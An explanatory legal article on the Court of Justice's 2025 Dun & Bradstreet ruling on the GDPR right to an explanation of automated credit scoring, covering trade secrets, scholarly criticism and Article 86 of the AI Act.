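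The information CK had received seemed to be wrong, so being able to check it mattered. The score disclosed to her indicated very good credit, yet the operator had refused her a €10 contract. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the case, assumes that D&B had sent the operator a different score. The Vienna court worried that the right of access would be useless if controllers could give incorrect information that nobody could verify. It referred questions to the Court of Justice in 2022 and did not withdraw them after the *SCHUFA* judgment, which had not settled how much detail controllers must give or how to treat trade secrets.

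### The Advocate General's opinion and its footnotes

Richard de la Tour delivered his opinion on 12 September 2024. He concluded, citing Selbst and Powles, that "meaningful information" needs a functional reading because the information is meant to let people use their rights under Article 22. The data subject must learn enough about the method and criteria to understand the result. At point 67 he reasoned that information on a technical subject has to come with explanations, so Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. He then noted that Recital 71 also mentions an explanation.

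Footnote 40, attached to that statement, cites Cabral's chapter after the words "See, inter alia", followed by an article by the legal scholar Maja Brkan on whether the right exists at all. Footnote 20 also lists the chapter, along with work by Wachter and colleagues and by Selbst and Powles. The Advocate General praises the publications in that list for the diversity of their positions, so including one does not imply agreement with it.

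Footnote 40 is better evidence of Cabral's view, because the Advocate General cites the chapter there to support a particular statement. But the footnote doesn't show that he took the idea from Cabral. In the preceding points, he relies mainly on the court's earlier judgments about copies of personal data and on the duty to inform people intelligibly. He also doesn't adopt three legal bases, since he places the right in Article 15(1)(h) alone.

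Richard de la Tour said an explanation should include the method, the criteria and their weighting. The data subject should be able to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between these and the result. But controllers would not have to disclose algorithms that only experts can understand. Anonymised examples of similar cases could help instead.

AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argued that an explanation short and plain enough for anyone to follow may not contain enough information to verify the result, and that comparable cases provide context but do not prove anything about the decision in question. It thought a strict test of verifiability could lead organisations to use simpler models for decisions with serious consequences.

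### What the controller must explain

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice compared translations of "meaningful information", as Selbst and Powles did, and treated their different meanings, such as usefulness, importance and intelligibility, as complementary. It read "the logic involved" to cover all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a controller automatically uses personal data to reach a specific result.

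The court relied more on the purpose of the right. It held that, for solely automated decisions, the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to let people state their point of view and contest the decision effectively. Those rights cannot fully protect someone who doesn't understand the reasons for the decision before contesting it. The court then cited Recital 71 and adopted the Advocate General's statement about a genuine right to an explanation, including the part about the result.

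In its formal answer, the court ruled that the data subject may require the controller to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to obtain a result such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Handing over only a complex formula does not meet this standard, nor does describing every step in detail. The controller must explain the system even if it is complex.

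For profiling like D&B's, the court suggested that the Vienna judges could find it enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, which a lender can give without disclosing its formula.

Lenders can't assume this will be enough, because the Court of Justice said only that a national court "could" accept it. The person must still be able to understand which of their data the controller used. If a lender's neural network has several hundred inputs, one sentence about a missed payment leaves out nearly all of them.

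The court also dealt with the contradiction in CK's scores. If D&B had made a separate profile for the operator and withheld it, CK could demand that profile as her own personal data. D&B would also have to explain why the result in that profile differed from the one it had disclosed. Controllers therefore have to explain the calculation behind the actual refusal, rather than a tidier one prepared for the customer.

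But the court did not repeat the Advocate General's test of an objectively verifiable link, or his requirement to disclose weightings. It held that people can check the accuracy of their personal data under the opening words of Article 15(1), which give access to the data themselves. A person could find a wrongly recorded missed payment this way, but not whether the lender had described its scoring method truthfully.

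### Trade secrets

Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, the right of access should not harm trade secrets or intellectual property, including copyright in software, but this should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. The Advocate General still expected few conflicts between the right of access and trade secrets, because controllers would rarely have to disclose the formula.

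When a controller claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, the Court of Justice requires it to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests and decides how much the data subject may see. In the invented example, it might let the lender keep its formula secret but order it to tell the applicant that the missed payment changed the outcome.

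The Court of Justice held that a member state cannot decide in advance how to balance the right of access against trade secrets. This ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

The Vienna court had also asked what rights the data subject has when the authority sees more information than the data subject does, and whether the data subject must always receive certain minimum information, such as the inputs and their influence on the score. The Court of Justice decided who balances the competing interests, but it set no such minimum and gave no deadline for the procedure.

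Dutch cases suggest that trade secrecy is often a weak defence. In the case note *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg*, Metikoš (2025) reports that Twitter, Uber and Ola failed to defeat requests by invoking trade secrets or other people's privacy. The bank Bunq succeeded by arguing instead that customers could use an explanation to evade its fraud detection.

### Which provisions now support the right

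If Cabral's three bases are the three that Wachter and colleagues tested, the judgment confirms one of them, the right of access in Article 15. Commentators disagree somewhat about how far it settles the old dispute. Metikoš argues that the words about "the result" refute the view that Article 15(1)(h) requires only a general explanation. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, more cautiously writes that the court "arguably confirmed" the right.

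The Court's formal answer mentions procedure and principles but does not expressly require the reasons for the result, which gives slight grounds for caution. Metikoš's reading is still the better one, because the controller must explain what it "actually applied" to this person's data, and a description that would be identical for every applicant is unlikely to do that.

The court relied on Article 22(3) and Recital 71 to support its view that the right of access under Article 15 must include an explanation, but it did not hold that Article 22(3) itself imposes a duty to explain. This could matter to a lender that cannot explain its decisions. If explanations were among the safeguards that Article 22(3) requires, the lender would be in breach before anyone complained, whereas under Article 15 it is in breach only once it fails to answer a request.

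Article 15 is easier for some people to use, though, because it covers solely automated decisions under all three exceptions, including those authorised by law. A benefits claimant can therefore ask for an explanation without first showing that the safeguards in Article 22(3) apply to them.

The ruling is less clear about Articles 13 and 14. The court repeated a statement from *SCHUFA* that the right of access "forms a whole" with the duties to notify, which suggests that "the logic involved" means the same thing in all three articles. But nobody had asked the court whether a notice must explain an individual result, and the timing problem with Article 13 remains.

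The court noted in passing, citing the 2024 judgment in *Másdi*, that Article 14 also covers personal data that the controller generates itself. This may support a right to explanation under Article 14. A credit score is such data, so an agency might have to send its notice after producing the score, when it could explain how it did so. The court did not draw this conclusion, and a future claimant would have to argue for it.

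### Whether an explanation is much of a remedy

Some critics accept that the law may require explanations but doubt that they help. Among them are Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, whose 2017 paper *Slave to the Algorithm?* is also on the Advocate General's reading list. They argued that the GDPR's conditions for an explanation were restrictive and unclear, and that the explanations computer scientists can extract from machine learning may not be what the law means by "meaningful information about the logic".

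They also feared a "transparency fallacy", in which people get a right they lack the time, money or expertise to use. They saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, such as the right to erasure, and in duties that apply before anyone suffers harm, such as impact assessments and certification.

The judgment makes it much clearer that the right exists, which answers part of their first objection. CK's experience supports the rest of the objection, because few people would persist for as long as she did. Her dispute arose from a €10 phone contract. She won in October 2019, but in February 2025 she was still in litigation over what D&B had to tell her.

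In the March 2025 post *Dun & Bradstreet*, Metikoš called the ruling a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions, partly because they get no in-depth technical information. A layperson may have no use for it, but a computer scientist working on their behalf might. The other reason is that Metikoš expects controllers to use the trade secrets procedure to cause delays, because authorities and courts already have too much work.

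Metikoš also objects that controllers write the explanations themselves and have an interest in placating people. Different techniques can produce contradictory explanations of the same opaque model, so a controller may be able to pick a convenient one. Metikoš concludes that the GDPR provides a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one, and would prefer that, when the stakes are high, organisations use models people can interpret directly.

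This goes too far as a statement of law, because a controller that describes a method it did not use has not explained what it "actually applied". But Metikoš is right about how hard it would be to catch such a controller. CK had reason to be suspicious because a good score didn't fit with a refusal. Someone who received a false but plausible explanation would have no such clue. A data protection authority could investigate, since the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs from a controller, but these authorities are overworked.

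Metikoš asks in the case note whether the right has become a "paper tiger", but still thinks it is useful. People can learn the main factors in their profile and how a change in their circumstances would have affected the result.

The Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade association for financial services on 11 March, less than two weeks after the judgment, to make credit-scoring companies aware of their duties.

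Researchers are still studying what counts as "meaningful". In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts about machine-generated explanations, using a credit example. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, which suggests that applicants without legal training may also struggle with them. *Going Beyond “Computer Says No”* (2026) argues that the court left the term's meaning open, and proposes guidelines that draw on computer science and the work of US standards agencies.

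Mike (2026) considers explainable AI (techniques for making a model's results understandable) legally necessary if people are to contest decisions, but insufficient without genuine human oversight, rights to challenge and impact assessments. Edwards and Veale made a similar argument nine years earlier.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act has an article headed "Right to explanation". Under the current text, as given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer (the organisation using an AI system) to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The system must be a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment and essential services, including credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

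Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a loan officer makes the final decision after reading the software's recommendation, the applicant could still ask what part the software played. The article could also apply to systems that use no personal data.

The AI Act's right to explanation applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), AlgoSoc therefore expected it to add little for decisions that the GDPR covers, and more for those in which humans and software share the work. AlgoSoc also warned that organisations might avoid the duty to explain by claiming that their system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, which can take the system out of the high-risk category.

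Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, examined decisions by courts and data protection authorities across the EU. They argue that the questions these bodies have faced about the scope and content of explanations, and about competing interests, will arise again under the AI Act's right to explanation.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, however, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, and postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. For systems listed in Annex III, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. According to a Council of the EU document on the Omnibus proposal, no system counts as high-risk until the rules apply, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then.

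The amended act covers high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that keeps an older scoring system unchanged may therefore never have to explain its decisions under Article 86. If the system refuses loans without meaningful human involvement, applicants can still ask for an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR.
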